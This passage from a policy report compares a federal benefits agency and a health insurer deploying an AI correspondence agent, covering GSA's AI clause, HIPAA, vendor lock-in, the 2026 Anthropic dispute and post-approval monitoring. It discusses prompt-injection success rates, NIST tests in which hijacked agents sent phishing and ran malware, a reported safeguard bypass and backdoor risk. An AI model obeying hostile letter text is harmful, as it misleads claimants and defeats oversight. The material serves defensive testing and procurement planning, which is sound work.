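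Under the new definition, the vendor is the first to decide which of the records in its systems count, and Tillipman observed that the June draft did not require it to record its decisions. An agency can address these problems by asking the vendor, before launch, to list every stream of operational data and explain how it classified each one and why.

General lessons are harder to control. While improving the agency's workflow, a vendor's engineers may learn that long forms confuse claimants, and later shorten the forms they sell to banks. Tillipman asks whether this still counts as using government data and suggests borrowing from the rules on contractors' conflicts of interest. If the same staff worked on both products, the agency could presume a prohibited use unless the vendor showed, for example with dated product plans, that it had developed the idea independently. That seems fair,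 though small vendors may not have enough engineers for two separate teams.

### Training, separation, human access and deletion

The March draft bans using government data for "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" any AI model, including models that third parties run. It also bans using the data for marketing, sales or other business decisions. The June draft kept both bans. If the agency pays for a model trained on its own letters, the March draft reserves that model for the government.

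The March draft calls for logical separation, so the vendor may use the same computers for several customers if access controls, labels or encryption keep their data apart. An assessor can check this by storing a distinctive phrase under one test account and trying to retrieve it from another. The check should include the memory feature, the search index and any cache of recent prompts, because developers sometimes add these after designing the main access controls.

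The March draft requires "eyes off" handling of government data. The vendor's staff may read the data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the vendor must record each instance in a log the government can see. This conflicts with the way model vendors often look for misuse, which is to have employees read suspicious conversations. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), contractors objected that a company building on another firm's model can't stop that firm's human reviews.

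The September clause gives providers of cloud hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A review for misuse might count as security, but the wording is unclear. The benefits agency should ask whether it does, because letters from distressed people sometimes mention violence or self-harm and may trigger a review more often than ordinary office documents do.

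The March draft requires the vendor to delete all government data, including backups and derivatives, when the contract ends and to certify the deletion in writing. The law firm PilieroMazza describes a similar duty in the June draft. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) adds that the June draft let contractors keep the data only while reasonably necessary. Because a certificate gives the agency only the vendor's word that the data was deleted, the agency benefits from holding the encryption key and destroying it when the contract ends.

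The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. For example, it still applies if a clerk opens a new feature and accepts terms that allow training. The vendor's system may follow the accepted terms anyway, so the agency should also switch off such features in the settings.

### Subcontractors and industry's objections

Flowdown drew some of the strongest objections. The June draft applied to companies according to their role, such as developing or operating the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's terms would reach companies throughout the supply chain that might have no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer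 may not know that a federal contractor is using its model, and has no reason to sign the contractor's terms.

Nvidia argued that a company's duties should depend on whether it handles the data instead of whether it created the model, and GSA largely agreed. Under the September clause, a subcontractor must accept the terms only if it handles government data. This includes the company that hosts the vendor's model but not a laboratory that only published a model. The contractor must show compliance through its subcontracts, subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

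Flowdown still does not cover some companies that hold the agency's data. In the example, the agency wrote its own scaffolding and hired the error-tracking company directly, so that company is not the model vendor's subcontractor. The clause binds that company only if its contract with the agency includes it. The team can find such gaps by comparing its list of places that hold data with its list of contracts.

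Companies also objected that the ownership terms could cover their own material. Suppose a vendor supplies a guide to benefits law and the agent quotes a paragraph from it in a reply. Under the March draft, the government would own the reply as an output, and the vendor might struggle to prove that it still owned the paragraph. The June draft added express protection for such "Background Data", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The September version widens the definition to include reference materials and knowledge bases that the vendor developed independently of the contract, and excludes them from outputs. This resolves most of the dispute without weakening protection for the claimant's details.

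Cost is harder to settle. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argued that the March terms might make selling through GSA not worth the cost for companies with little federal revenue, leaving the government with less capable vendors. This is plausible for a vendor that sells agencies its ordinary product through FedRAMP 20x, because separate storage, logged staff access and special handling of usage records could force it to build a government version. A vendor that already runs a government version under Rev5 has less to add.

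GSA narrowed the clause but did not give PSC the phased timetable it wanted, and the clause became mandatory for new contracts three weeks after GSA issued it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, told Will that several parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms "a significant improvement". Both groups commented before the clause became mandatory, so neither had much experience of it in use.

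### Federal records and CUI

The clause mainly restricts the vendor, while federal records law restricts the agency. Under the Federal Records Act, information in any form that an agency makes or receives in its work can be a record, and the agency may destroy a record only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The claimant's letter and the reply clearly qualify as records. The log entry that explains why the agent changed her address probably does too, because it is the evidence for an official action. Temporary files usually fall under a general schedule that lets the agency delete them once it no longer needs them.

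Before launch, the agency's records officer should match each place in the table to a records schedule. This matters most for places the vendor controls. If the vendor's memory feature holds the only copy of a record, deleting it at the end of the contract could be unlawful destruction, so the agency has to export the record first. The March draft lets the government direct the vendor in writing to do something other than delete the data, which would give the agency time to export it.

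The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their purposes, and to publish a notice about any system from which they retrieve records by a person's name or number. If an AI agent keeps notes in a memory that it searches by claimant number, the agency may need to publish a new notice or amend an old one. Claimants can generally ask to see and correct their records, but the agency can't let them do so if nobody knows the notes exist.

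Some of the letters will also contain CUI. Copies of CUI are still protected, so a summary that repeats a protected medical detail is also CUI, as is the log entry that contains the summary. Staff may share CUI only for a lawful government purpose, which does not include satisfying a developer's curiosity about how the agent handled a letter. When staff destroy CUI, they must make it unreadable and irrecoverable.

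The agency has to recognise CUI before it can apply these rules. *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) describes contractors still struggling to work out what they must protect and who has to identify it. Members of the public don't mark their letters as CUI, so a clerk or software would have to sort 10,000 a day. Treating every letter as CUI is simpler. The system already needs a moderate confidentiality rating, so this mainly adds stricter rules for sharing and disposal.

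### Commercial data terms

The insurer starts from the vendor's standard contract. According to Tillipman, such contracts typically let the vendor keep operational information about how customers use its product, draw general lessons from it, and improve the product for everyone. The insurer can negotiate, but a vendor has less reason to make exceptions for one company than for the federal government.

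Default training policies depend on the type of account. The large model vendors' business and API terms generally rule out training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI adopted this default for its API in March 2023. Consumer accounts often allow training unless the user switches it off. In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed. If an employee pastes a difficult letter into a personal account, the letter therefore falls under different terms from the agent's. Vendors can revise their defaults, so the insurer should write the training ban into its contract instead of relying on a policy page.

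A vendor that promises not to train on the data it receives can still keep copies. Vendors have commonly kept API prompts for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Some offer zero retention, which means the service discards the prompt and answer once it has replied. This suits the correspondence agent because the scaffolding already stores everything the agent needs. But zero retention usually requires the vendor's approval and may not cover features that store data, such as uploaded files or vendor-run memory. The vendor may also keep material that its safety checks flag.

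Zero retention also protects against events that neither the vendor nor the customer controls. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API data until that September. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no conversations of theirs to preserve.

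HIPAA requires the model vendor to sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the vendor may use and disclose health information, requires it to bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and requires it to return or destroy the information when the agreement ends, if feasible. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule also limits how much information the insurer should send the vendor. If a member only asks when her new card will arrive, the scaffolding doesn't need to send the vendor her diagnoses.

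HIPAA protects information about identifiable patients, but it gives the insurer no protection like that for government usage context. A vendor may remove the identifiers and use the remaining data if the agreement permits. HIPAA would not cover monthly figures showing which claims the insurer is slow to pay. An insurer concerned about this has to add a confidentiality term covering usage data or refuse permission to de-identify.

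Some large employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire the insurer only to run the plan. The insurer is then the business associate, and the employer's plan may impose stricter limits on storage or suppliers. Because these limits can differ by plan, the scaffolding should use ordinary code to sort letters by plan before the agent sends their text anywhere.

European data-protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would apply if the insurer offered plans to people in the EU. It requires a data-processing agreement with any company that handles personal data on the insurer's behalf. The vendor may process the data only on the insurer's documented instructions, needs authorisation to use subcontractors, and must delete or return the data when its work ends. The insurer would also need a legal basis for handling health information and for sending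 it outside Europe.

These rules weaken the claim that the GSA clause is wholly unlike commercial practice. A vendor that serves hospitals or European companies already passes data terms to its suppliers and deletes data when contracts end. The claim is more convincing for usage records and visible logs of staff access, which ordinary commercial contracts rarely cover.

### Full logs and minimal data

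Security investigators want the full text the model received, because a hostile letter can look harmless in a summary. Privacy rules favour keeping as little of that text as possible. The March draft of the GSA clause requires agents to show summaries of their intermediate steps and the vendor to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but it also calls for tools to stop personal information from persisting in the system.

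The scaffolding can avoid part of the conflict by storing each letter once. Each log entry can then hold a reference to the letter, the version of the instructions, a copy of the relevant fields from the claimant's record, and a fingerprint of the full prompt. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. An investigator can rebuild the prompt from its parts and check it against the fingerprint. This keeps a million extra copies of people's letters out of the log, but the prompt can be rebuilt only while the original letter exists.

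Government and commercial deployments decide differently how long to keep the text. Under a 2021 OMB memo, M-21-31, federal agencies must keep most kinds of system log searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. If the agency applied this to full prompts, it would hold the text of about 9 million letters. The memo predates AI agents, so the team should check for newer instructions, but records schedules are also a reason for the agency to keep more. The agency therefore relies on limiting who can read the logs. For example, an investigator might see the list of actions immediately but need a second person's approval to open a letter.

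The insurer has more freedom to delete. HIPAA requires it to keep certain security documentation for six years, and some companies apply the same period to their logs, although the rule doesn't plainly require this. Keeping the full text of every letter for six years would require storing almost 22 million letters. If the insurer instead kept the full text for six years only where the agent changed an address or released a payment (at most 600 letters a day), and for 90 days otherwise, it would store about 2.2 million.

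This saving can make some complaints harder to investigate. A reply that leaked another member's diagnosis involves no payment or address change, so if the member complains after four months, the insurer may be unable to find out what went wrong. The insurer can reduce this risk by also keeping the text of any reply that its automated checks blocked or a clerk corrected. Both organisations need a way to suspend automatic deletion during an investigation or lawsuit, and they should test it before they need it.

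### The two deployments compared

The retention periods for memory and the insurer's logs are assumptions.

| | Benefits agency | Health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits on the vendor | The GSA AI clause, which overrides the vendor's standard terms | The negotiated contract and business associate agreement |
| Training | Banned in both drafts; confirm in the contract | Usually off by default for API customers; banned in the contract |
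| Vendor's copies of prompts | Kept only as long as the contract allows | Zero retention if the vendor agrees, otherwise up to 30 days |
| Access by vendor staff | Only where necessary to perform the contract | As the business associate agreement permits |
| Usage patterns | Protected if they reveal how the government works | Protected only if the contract says so |
| Vendor's subcontractors | The clause applies if they handle government data | The same HIPAA restrictions apply if they handle health information |
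| Agent's memory | Notes in the claimant's file, on a records schedule | Notes in the member's file, deleted after 90 days |
| Action log | 30 months, or longer if the records schedule requires it | Full text for six years after a payment or address change, otherwise 90 days |
| End of the contract | Export federal records, then have the vendor delete its copies and certify it | Have the vendor return or destroy health information if feasible |
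| Requests from the people concerned | Access and correction under the Privacy Act | Access and amendment under HIPAA |

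## Choosing vendors and keeping the ability to change them

The benefits agency and the insurer both depend on a model vendor that can raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw the model. A government can also order the vendor's customers to stop using it. In 2026, several federal agencies lost access to a leading US vendor's models within days of such an order.

### Three meanings of vendor neutrality

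People who ask for "vendor neutrality" may want any of the following:

- **Neutral guidance** describes a safeguard without naming a product. "The payment tool must reject expired tokens" is neutral, while "use this company's login service" is not.
- **Neutral purchasing** keeps competition open, so that any supplier able to do the job can bid.
- **Neutral design** lets the buyer replace a model or tool without rebuilding the agent.

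An agency can follow vendor-neutral guidance, hold a fair competition and still end up with an agent that works with only one vendor's model. Designing an agent to work with other vendors' models takes engineering work, which an agency is likely to skip if it assumes that a fair purchase was enough.

### Federal rules on competition and lock-in

NIST guidance does not require particular products, and when a publication mentions a commercial product, NIST usually adds that this is not an endorsement. Purchasing law is stricter, because the Competition in Contracting Act generally requires agencies to open their contracts to competition. An agency that wants to specify a brand or buy from one supplier without competition normally has to justify the decision in writing.

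The main federal policy on keeping AI vendors replaceable is M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI. It warns agencies about costly dependence on a single vendor and tells them to guard against it with contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and transparent pricing. It covers contracts that agencies have put out to bid since about October 2025. GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026 still used a definition from the memo, but OMB can amend its memos at any time, so a buying team should check the current text.

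A discounted deal can lead to lock-in. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Anthropic's Claude to all its workers in December 2025, and the discounted federal deal for Claude was due to end on 31 October 2026. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department planned a contract with Anthropic alone before opening a wider competition. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, reports that the purpose was to keep Claude running when the $1 deal expired. A short extension is a sensible way to avoid cutting off the whole workforce, but it also gives staff more time to build their work around one product before rivals can bid.

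GSA then negotiated a new government-wide deal that gives agencies 40% off Claude's usage prices with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Vendors charge for usage by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. Without a minimum purchase, the contract itself adds little cost to leaving, but spending is harder to predict. As an illustration, assume the correspondence agent uses 20,000 tokens per letter at a list price of $3 per million. It would cost $600 a day at list price and $360 with the discount. If the discount ended, the agency would pay an extra $87,600 a year, or two-thirds more. A replacement that costs less per token may also use more tokens, so the team should compare the cost per letter.

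### From a foreign-component ban to foreign-control terms

M-25-22 also directs agencies to favour American AI. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* reports that GSA's March draft went further, prohibiting foreign AI systems in GSA contracts, along with any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled. GSA defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States".

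There is a security argument for some limit of this kind, because a foreign government could force a developer to plant a backdoor in a model, and testers have no reliable way to find one. But the draft covered far more than that risk, and few vendors could have complied with it. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) objected that US companies also use overseas developers, foreign training data and open-source components from international communities. According to Pullin and colleagues, critics noted that the ban extended to open-source data and research.

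The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. According to Crowell & Moring, it also allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, if they created no security or foreign-control risk. Contractors would still have to prove that a component posed no risk at all. ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to replace the absolute wording with a risk-based standard modelled on NIST's. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

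The September clause keeps requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. It treats open models differently from the drafts, and defines them by what their developers publish. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives the definitions.

| Type | What is public | Must the contractor pass the foreign-control terms to subcontractors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | The model's design, parameters (the numbers it learned in training), code and datasets | No |
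| Open-LLM component | Source code under an open licence | No |
| Open-weight model | The parameters, but not the training code and data | Yes, if the subcontractor handles government data |

The distinction makes some sense, because a reviewer can search published training data for poisoned material but can learn little from the parameters alone about how a model will behave. However, published training sets are so large that perhaps nobody has searched them. Most popular downloadable models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight, so the exception helps only a few products.

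The exception removes only the duty to pass the terms on, so the main contractor still has to comply with them. A contractor that hires a company to host an open-weight model has to put the terms in that company's contract. A contractor that hosts the model itself has no subcontractor for that work, but it should still ask the contracting officer whether a foreign-built model is acceptable. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars defence offices from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

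Political content is another possible ground for excluding a model. The drafts required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles", a term that had mostly disappeared by September. The clause now requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, Will reports, but the government may still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A vendor can't easily prepare for those tests because the government chooses the factors they assess.

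### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The largest disruption of 2026 involved a US company, so rules on foreign control would not have prevented it. Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

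President Trump then banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Agencies began to halt their use of Claude, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). On 6 March, the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

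The government's main argument was about reliability. Hegseth said Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company also said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

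Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it and denied it proper notice. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its vendor, but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive settings, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

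On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and cited the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

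| Measure against Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Exclusion of Claude from the Defense Department's supply chain | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Parallel designation under a different law | Struck down |
| Government-wide ban | Blocked |
| Order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked |

The courts disagreed about the government's motives, but their orders can coexist. The Defense Department may keep Claude out of its information systems, including when a contractor does the integration. Civilian agencies may use it, as the new GSA deal confirms. An insurer with no defence work is largely unaffected. An insurer that ran a military health plan would need a different model for any part of its agent that belonged to a Defense Department system.

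### The government's licence to use a model

GSA published its first draft clause on the same day as the Defense Department's removal order. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful" government purpose. Anthropic had just refused similar terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft right after the "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The timing suggests a connection between the draft and the dispute, though GSA may have been working on the clause for months.

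An agency that builds its operations on a model needs to know that the vendor won't forbid an ordinary government task halfway through the contract. But "lawful" is a broad standard that could require a vendor to support uses it considered unsafe and had never tested. The licence drew heavy criticism, and GSA retreated from it in the later versions.

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of at most 25% of the order's value.

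Without the broad licence, the benefits agency has to read the vendor's usage policy. Some policies restrict automated decisions about public benefits or insurance that no person reviews. The correspondence agent pays up to $500 on its own, so before signing, the agency should get written confirmation that the vendor allows this.

### What a sudden ban does to an agent

The Defense Department allowed up to 180 days for removal, but a Commerce Department order on 12 June left no time to prepare. It blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users immediately. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Fable 5's return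 on 30 June. The company restored Mythos 5 only for selected US organisations.

The June withdrawal affected private companies as well as agencies. The practical damage was probably limited because the models were only days old, and few organisations could have built an important agent on them. Losing an established model just as suddenly would be much worse. If the correspondence agent stopped for 18 days, 180,000 letters would pile up. At five minutes a letter, clerks would need 15,000 hours to answer them, which would cost $750,000 at $50 an hour.

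The agent would also lose anything it kept with the vendor, such as memory notes, saved prompts and logs. Other products might fail too. The software that scans letters and the tool that sorts them by language could use the same model under another company's name. The team should ask each supplier which models its product calls, because a ban could apply to all of these products.

Buying the same model through two cloud companies protects an agency if one of them fails, but not if the government bans the model or its developer withdraws it. In those cases, the agency needs a model from a different developer.

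### Making a model replaceable

A model gateway is a program that sits between the scaffolding and the vendors' APIs. The scaffolding sends every request in one format, and the gateway translates it for whichever model the owner has chosen. Without a gateway, developers who switch vendors have to change every part of the scaffolding that calls the old API.

Every letter passes through the gateway, which also holds the credentials for every model, so it belongs inside the system boundary and needs the same protection as the claimant database. If it fails, the agent stops even when the models are working. A commercial gateway also adds a supplier for the agency to assess. It may not support features that only one vendor offers, so the team may have to give up some performance to remain able to change vendors.

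Open protocols do a similar job for tools. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and other large vendors adopted. A tool that follows it describes what it does and accepts requests in a standard format, so the address tool can work with scaffolding built for another model. The protocol doesn't make a tool safe, so the payment tool still needs its own $500 limit.

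The agency should keep its standing instructions, logs, memory notes and test letters in its own storage, in formats that other software can read. If it pays a vendor to fine-tune a model, it may be unable to move the tuned model to another vendor, but it can keep the training examples and reuse them there.

Prompts are easy to copy but harder to reuse with another model, because developers spend months adjusting them to suit how one model behaves. Given the instruction "stop if the documents are incomplete", one model might reject a blurred scan, while another might accept a letter with a page missing. To find out whether it can switch models, the team can run 1,000 invented letters through a second model twice a year and count the wrong results.

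### Security differences between models

A replacement model that does the same work equally well may be much easier to attack. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the leading US models it tested. In NIST's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Those models are now old, and NIST is a US agency that was comparing US products with a foreign rival's, so the figure is best treated as evidence that large differences can exist.

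The 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues described found an even wider gap, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The models at both ends came from US companies, Anthropic and Google. An agency therefore can't judge a model's resistance to attack by where its developer is based, and the foreign-control terms can't replace testing. Developers have since replaced these models too, so the ranking may have changed.

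Even with a review step that stops nine in ten attacks, about 2 attacks a year would succeed against the correspondence agent at the competition's lowest rate, and about 31 at its highest.

Old attack letters are useful for testing a new model, but they are not enough. In NIST's hijacking tests, attacks that testers wrote for a particular model worked far better than existing ones. If the agency reuses only the letters it wrote for its old model, the replacement may pass because nobody has studied its weaknesses yet.

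### Why a company may choose one vendor

A private company can usually pick a vendor without holding a competition. It may prefer to use a single vendor to get a volume discount, to have a model that already works with its office software, or to negotiate only one contract. With a single vendor, the insurer also needs only one HIPAA agreement and has only one SOC 2 report to read each year.

The insurer can compare the savings from an exclusive contract with the cost of an outage. Suppose usage costs $219,000 a year at list price, a vendor offers 20% off for exclusivity, and keeping a tested second model ready takes 260 hours a year at $120 an hour. The exclusive contract would save $43,800 on usage and $31,200 on testing, or $75,000 a year in total. If an 18-day outage would cost $750,000, the contract pays off only if the annual chance of such an outage is below 10%. This assumes that the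 second model would prevent the whole loss, and it leaves out the harm to members whose letters go unanswered.

Many companies could reasonably accept that risk for an agent that drafts marketing copy. The insurer has less reason to, because its members need answers about their care. It could instead refuse the exclusive term and keep the second model only for urgent letters, which would require less testing. Financial firms in the EU have less choice, because DORA requires them to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical functions.

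### Replacing the correspondence agent's model

Suppose the benefits agency has 180 days to replace its model, and another vendor already holds a Class C certification. The payment limit, the record-by-record tokens and the approval queue are ordinary code, so they stay the same. The hours below are assumptions.

| Work | Why the agency has to do it again | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check the contract, the foreign-control terms and the usage policy | The supplier is new | 60 |
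| Review the certification package and configure the service | The old certification covers only the old vendor's service | 80 |
| Adapt the prompts, the form and the tool descriptions | Developers wrote them for the old model | 160 |
| Run all 3,750 attack tests, then write and run new attacks | Resistance differs between models | 250 |
| Repeat the accuracy and fairness tests and update the impact assessment | The new model may misread different people's letters | 120 |
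| Test the new connection, the logs and the stop drill | The address and credential have changed | 60 |
| Export records and have the old vendor delete its copies | The old contract is ending | 40 |
| Update the security plan | The system has a new component | 60 |
| Authorizing official's review | The ATO letter names the old model | 20 |
| Total | | 850 |

The total is $102,000, about half the cost of the first approval. The work might take nine weeks, well within the 180-day deadline if a certified replacement exists. If the agency had no warning, nine weeks without an agent would leave its clerks with 630,000 letters. The agency would also pay most of the bill. Even if the old vendor were at fault and every hour counted as decommissioning, its liability would be capped at $32,850 on an order worth $131,400 a year.

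Suppose the new model follows the instructions in 60 of the 3,750 hostile letters, a rate of 1.6%, and the old one followed none. At ten attacks a day, that would mean about 58 successful attacks a year before review. The official could refuse the swap, or approve it on condition that clerks review every payment as well as every address change. If the official approves it, the agent should go back to drafting letters for a few weeks, because the clerks can't predict the new model's mistakes from their experience with the old one.

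The insurer has to repeat the same prompt work and attack tests. It reads the new vendor's SOC 2 report instead of a FedRAMP package, and signs a HIPAA agreement before sending any letters. It also has to update the agent's description in its own SOC 2 report. An AIUC-1 certificate for the old version may no longer apply, and some of the insurer's 40 customers may have contracts that require notice before a new company receives their members' data. If a contract requires 60 days' notice, the insurer can't send that customer's letters to the new model until the 60 days have passed, even if it has finished the tests.

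Either organisation can do much of this work in advance by having two models tested and approved from the start. The ATO letter would name both, and the agency could switch within a day. However, the agency would have to retest the spare model whenever the vendor changed it, which costs money every year for a model it may never use.

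## Monitoring, model changes and incidents after approval

An authorizing official approves one version of the correspondence agent, but the agent soon changes. Suppose the agency's staff edit the standing instructions once a month and one of the tools every two months, and the vendor replaces the model twice a year. That makes 20 changes a year, so by the end of a three-year authorization the agent will have changed 60 times since the assessor tested it. Over that time, attackers also learn, and clerks get used to clicking "approve".

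### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Nightly attack tests, like those suggested for the military benefits office, are the cheapest protection. Suppose the office tests 150 hostile letters a night, and a model update has raised the attack success rate from almost nothing to 1.6%. The first night's test has about a 91% chance of including a successful attack. If the update raised the rate to only 0.1%, the chance is about 14% a night and 65% over a week. The real chances are lower, because these figures assume that every attempt is independent, and repeats of the same letters are not. Nightly tests therefore catch large changes quickly but may miss small ones for months.

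Metrics from live operation reveal problems unrelated to attacks. Useful metrics for this agent include payments per hour and the number of replies that automated checks block.

Some vendors let customers request a dated version of a model, which stops the model from changing unannounced until the vendor retires that version. The agency should use a dated version if it can.

The ATO letter should list the changes staff may make themselves. A new greeting needs only the nightly tests, while a new tool, a higher payment limit or a different model should go back to the official for approval. Changes to the instructions are the hardest to classify. For example, "Resolve hardship cases quickly" sounds like advice about tone, but a model might treat it as permission to pay people.

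### What FedRAMP requires of the vendor

Under the 2026 rules, a certified provider must keep producing evidence, including the automated checks behind its Key Security Indicators. The continuous monitoring rules follow FedRAMP's general timetable and become mandatory for existing services on 1 January 2027.

Two sets of rules on vulnerabilities take effect sooner. They become mandatory for new and existing services on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) set the December date to match a directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The rules move providers away from traditional vulnerability scanning and towards ranking flaws by exposure and threat. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* also requires providers to identify and report on flaws likely to affect federal customers. The same rules include an item for agencies on reviewing those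 reports, so someone at the benefits agency will need to review them. According to Crowell & Moring, every remaining grace period in the 2026 rules expires on 1 February 2028, and services that don't comply by then lose their certification.

Since July, FedRAMP's public marketplace has shown agencies whether a certified service is in remediation or under a corrective action plan, along with the service's certification history, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026). FedRAMP also tests providers' security inboxes every quarter.

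None of this replaces the agency's nightly tests, because FedRAMP doesn't require providers to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability.

### What a SOC 2 report leaves uncovered

A SOC 2 Type II report covers only its audit period. Suppose the insurer's model vendor has a report for January to June, the auditor issues it in August, and the insurer reads it in December. The insurer has no audited evidence of the vendor's controls for the past five months. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which their own management states that the controls haven't changed materially. No auditor checks this letter.

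Even within the audit period, the vendor may have replaced the model several times without affecting any control in the report, so the insurer has to address model changes in its contract.

### Model changes under the GSA AI clause

The GSA AI clause is a good template for such terms. According to Will, the contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that makes outputs markedly more biased, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

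The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may learn of it only after harm has occurred. Suppose a vendor updates its model on 1 March, finds on 20 March that the new version resists attacks less well, and tells the agency on 27 March. By then the agent has run on the weaker model for 26 days. At ten attacks a day and a 1.6% success rate, about four attacks would have got past the model in that time.

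The clause gives more warning when a vendor retires a model. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to provide access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava cautions that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

Thirty days is also tight. The earlier estimate for a new vendor's model allowed 530 hours for adapting the prompts and repeating the attack, accuracy and fairness tests. If a successor from the same vendor needed as much, three people would have to work on it full time for slightly over a month. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard and API to shut down on the same day. A team that ran its tests there would have had to rebuild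 them while testing a new model, so the agency should keep its test software as well as its test letters.

The protection is weaker if the agency buys the model through another company. When the developer sets the retirement date, the contractor only has to notify the agency within five business days of receiving the news and make "best efforts" to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. An agency in this position should check the developer's retirement page itself.

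### Violations, government testing and suspension

The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. For example, if a vendor's engineer trains a model on the agency's letters, the vendor must give this notice even if the model works correctly.

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the deployed system matters because a model can behave differently in the live service than in a demonstration. The benefits agency can send its hostile letters to the endpoint it uses, without asking the vendor for results. It should try this before launch to confirm that the test interface exists, because the right to test is of little use without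 one.

The government's right to test models extends to political content, which worries civil liberties groups. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that testing for bias is reasonable but that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An official who disliked a model's answers could therefore test it on vague grounds and then suspend its use, which the government may do at any time.

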